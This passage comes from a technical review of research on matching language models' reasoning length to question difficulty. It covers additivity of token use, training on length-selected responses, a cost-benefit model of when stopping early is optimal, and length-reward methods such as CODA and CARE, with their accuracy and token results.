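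The result is different with harder questions. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models several problems in each prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K stayed at 96.2% with 3 to 12 problems per prompt. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 81.7% to 52.5% with 2 to 5 problems per prompt. One of the model's most common errors was to leave some of the problems out of its reasoning.

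Using fewer tokens than additivity predicts can be efficient on easy questions but lead to wrong answers on hard ones, and nMAD is the same in both cases. A model that writes 5,000 tokens on a pair instead of 8,000 has a deviation of 0.375 whether its accuracy stays the same or halves. LoRe-Compo is good evidence that current models' token use isn't additive, but we need the accuracy on each pair to tell whether that is a fault.

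### Training for additive length

Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models to be more additive. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, answered each question and each pair eight times, giving 512 combinations of one response to the first question, one to the second and one to the pair. The researchers considered only combinations in which all three answers were correct, and chose the one where the combined length of the two single-question responses was closest to the length of the response to the pair. They fine-tuned each small model on about 3,900 of these responses. As a control, they trained the same models on correct responses chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

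| Model | Before training | Random correct responses | Additive responses | Gain over the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 47.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% | 4.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 59.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 4.4 points |

The control shows that copying a stronger model explains between about a third and two thirds of each gain. The additive responses account for another 1.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's nMAD fell from 0.528 to 0.314. On the cookie and polynomial pair, the model now averaged 4,300 tokens and got both answers right 87.5% of the time. In the printed response, it adds the 11 numbers one at a time, then repeats the sum to check it.

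Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra points to better compliance with the compute law. That is possible, but their selection rule also changes the length of the training examples. Suppose the larger model's correct responses take 1,000 or 2,000 tokens on each single question and 2,100 or 2,600 on the pair. The rule picks the 1,000-token response for each single question, while a random choice would average 1,500. Because joint responses are usually shorter than the two single responses combined, the rule tends to favour short single responses and long joint ones.

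Short responses could matter a lot because the evaluation stopped every response at 10,240 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 71.6% on MATH500 before training and 77.6% after. Pan and colleagues gave the original model about 32,000 tokens, and it scored 83.4%. Other settings differed too, but the original model was probably reaching the 10,240-token limit on many questions. If so, training it to give shorter responses would raise its score without improving its reasoning. A control trained on equally short responses whose lengths don't add up would help show whether the gain came from shorter responses or better reasoning.

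The training also made DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's compute more monotonic. Its Spearman correlation on LoRe-Mono rose from 0.875 to 0.977 over all templates and from 0.151 to 0.914 in code, although the training questions were all mathematical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcing compositionality can improve monotonicity. However, they compare the trained model with the untrained one, not with the control. The larger model that wrote the training responses has a correlation of 0.980 in code, so training on any of its correct responses might have had the same effect. Training on responses that always contain reasoning may also have stopped the model from skipping its reasoning on some code questions.

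### When giving up is the best choice

It isn't obvious that an ideal model would write more on every harder question. As an illustration, suppose the chance of success after *t* tokens is 1 − exp(−t/κ), where κ now stands for difficulty in tokens. A model that writes κ tokens has a 63% chance of success. If a success is worth V and each token costs c, the expected profit is

V(1 − exp(−t/κ)) − ct

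It pays to continue as long as the next token adds more value than it costs. The two are equal at

t = κ ln(V/(cκ))

If κ is at least V/c, even the first token is worth no more than the compute it uses, so the best choice is to write nothing. The table assumes that a success is worth the same as 10,000 tokens.

| Difficulty κ | Best number of tokens | Chance of success | Expected profit, in tokens |
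| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 90% | 6,697 |
| 3,679 | 3,679 | 63% | 2,642 |
| 8,000 | 1,785 | 20% | 215 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The best number of tokens rises until κ is 3,679 and then falls. Over ten equally spaced levels of κ from 1,000 to 10,000, a model that always used the best number would have a Spearman correlation of −0.66. If a right answer were worth 100,000 tokens instead, the best number would rise over all ten levels and the correlation would be 1. So a model that always uses the best number of tokens can pass or fail a monotonicity test, depending on how much a right answer is worth.

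The fall also depends on the model knowing in advance how hard the question is. Suppose it doesn't know, but it stops when it recognises a correct answer and gives up after 10,000 tokens. It will average 1,000 tokens when κ is 1,000, about 5,700 when κ is 8,000 and about 9,500 when κ is 100,000. Compute then never falls as difficulty rises, and the hopeless questions get the most. The drop in tokens that some models show on very hard problems could be sensible if they can tell that a problem is beyond them, but harmful if they are only guessing.

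Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, uses the mathematics of search to derive the same formula for a different problem, dividing a fixed number of separate attempts among many questions. The resulting best allocation gives the most attempts to questions of intermediate difficulty. Bae surveyed 221 papers on allocating compute and found at least 13 that give the most attempts to the hardest questions.

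How well that works depends on the questions. Bae gave the best of these rules each question's true success rate and an average of 16 attempts per question. With Llama-3-70B, which solves MATH problems 48% of the time, the rule achieved 74% of the possible improvement over dividing attempts equally. With Pythia-1.4B, which solves them 1.3% of the time, it achieved none. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that the best allocation on MATH gives extra compute mainly to problems of medium difficulty.

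Both studies divide a budget among questions and don't look at when a single chain of reasoning should stop. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *To Think or Not to Think*. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models and compared accuracy at different lengths. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct response. On the hardest questions, long responses were barely more accurate than short ones. This is consistent with the idea that extra tokens help little on those questions, but it doesn't prove that they would be useless, because the researchers didn't set the lengths.

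### Training models to match compute to difficulty

CODA starts from the same trade-off between the value of a success and the cost of tokens, but Wu and colleagues conclude that harder questions should get more tokens. They assume that an extra token helps at least as much on a harder question as on an easier one. In the illustration above, this is false until about 2,400 tokens, because up to that point an extra token adds more to the chance of success when κ is 1,000 than when it is 8,000. Wu and colleagues say that the assumption only motivates their method and that the method doesn't depend on it.

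During training, the model attempts each question 16 times, and its success rate serves as the difficulty measure:

- If it succeeds more than 75% of the time, longer correct answers earn a smaller reward.
- If it succeeds less than 25% of the time, longer correct answers earn a larger reward.
- A wrong answer earns nothing, whatever its length.

For example, when all 16 attempts are right, a relatively long answer might receive 0.82 and a short one 0.98. When only two are right, the long one might receive 1.09 and the short one 1.01.

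For the 8B model, CODA used an average of 2,982 tokens across eight tests, compared with 3,546 for GRPO, with nearly the same accuracy (65.6% and 65.5%, respectively). Nearly all the reduction came from easier questions. CODA also used slightly fewer tokens than GRPO on the two AIME tests, so the bonus for long answers did not make reasoning longer on average there.

In CODA, Wu and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to wrong answers on hard questions. Responses became much longer, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not improve. *DARE* (2026) uses a limited bonus of this kind to discourage the model from giving up early. The CODA result is a reason to doubt that this helps, although a strict limit on the bonus may prevent the worst padding.

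Simple length rewards can also backfire. When He and colleagues penalised length on every question, Qwen3-4B's responses got shorter at first and then lengthened again, mostly because its wrong answers grew longer. Rewarding length led to more repetition later in training. Their method, CARE, splits 16 attempts at a question into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards shorter or longer responses depending on which half was more accurate, so it doesn't assume that harder questions need more tokens. The table compares CARE with GRPO and with two methods that adjust length to difficulty, ALP and DAST, for Qwen3-4B on four mathematics tests.

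| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| GRPO | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| DAST | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

Adjusting length to difficulty therefore ranged from harmful to slightly helpful in this comparison. CARE's advantage may come partly from the evaluation's 16,384-token limit, since shorter responses are less likely to be cut off. Developers still adjust length to difficulty despite these mixed results. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a length reward based partly on ALP.

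Neither CODA nor CARE teaches a model to stop early on questions it cannot solve. If all 16 attempts fail, CODA gives each one a reward of zero, and CARE measures no difference between the shorter and longer halves of the attempts. Reasoning length then has no effect on the reward, so a model can keep writing tens of thousands of tokens on these questions.
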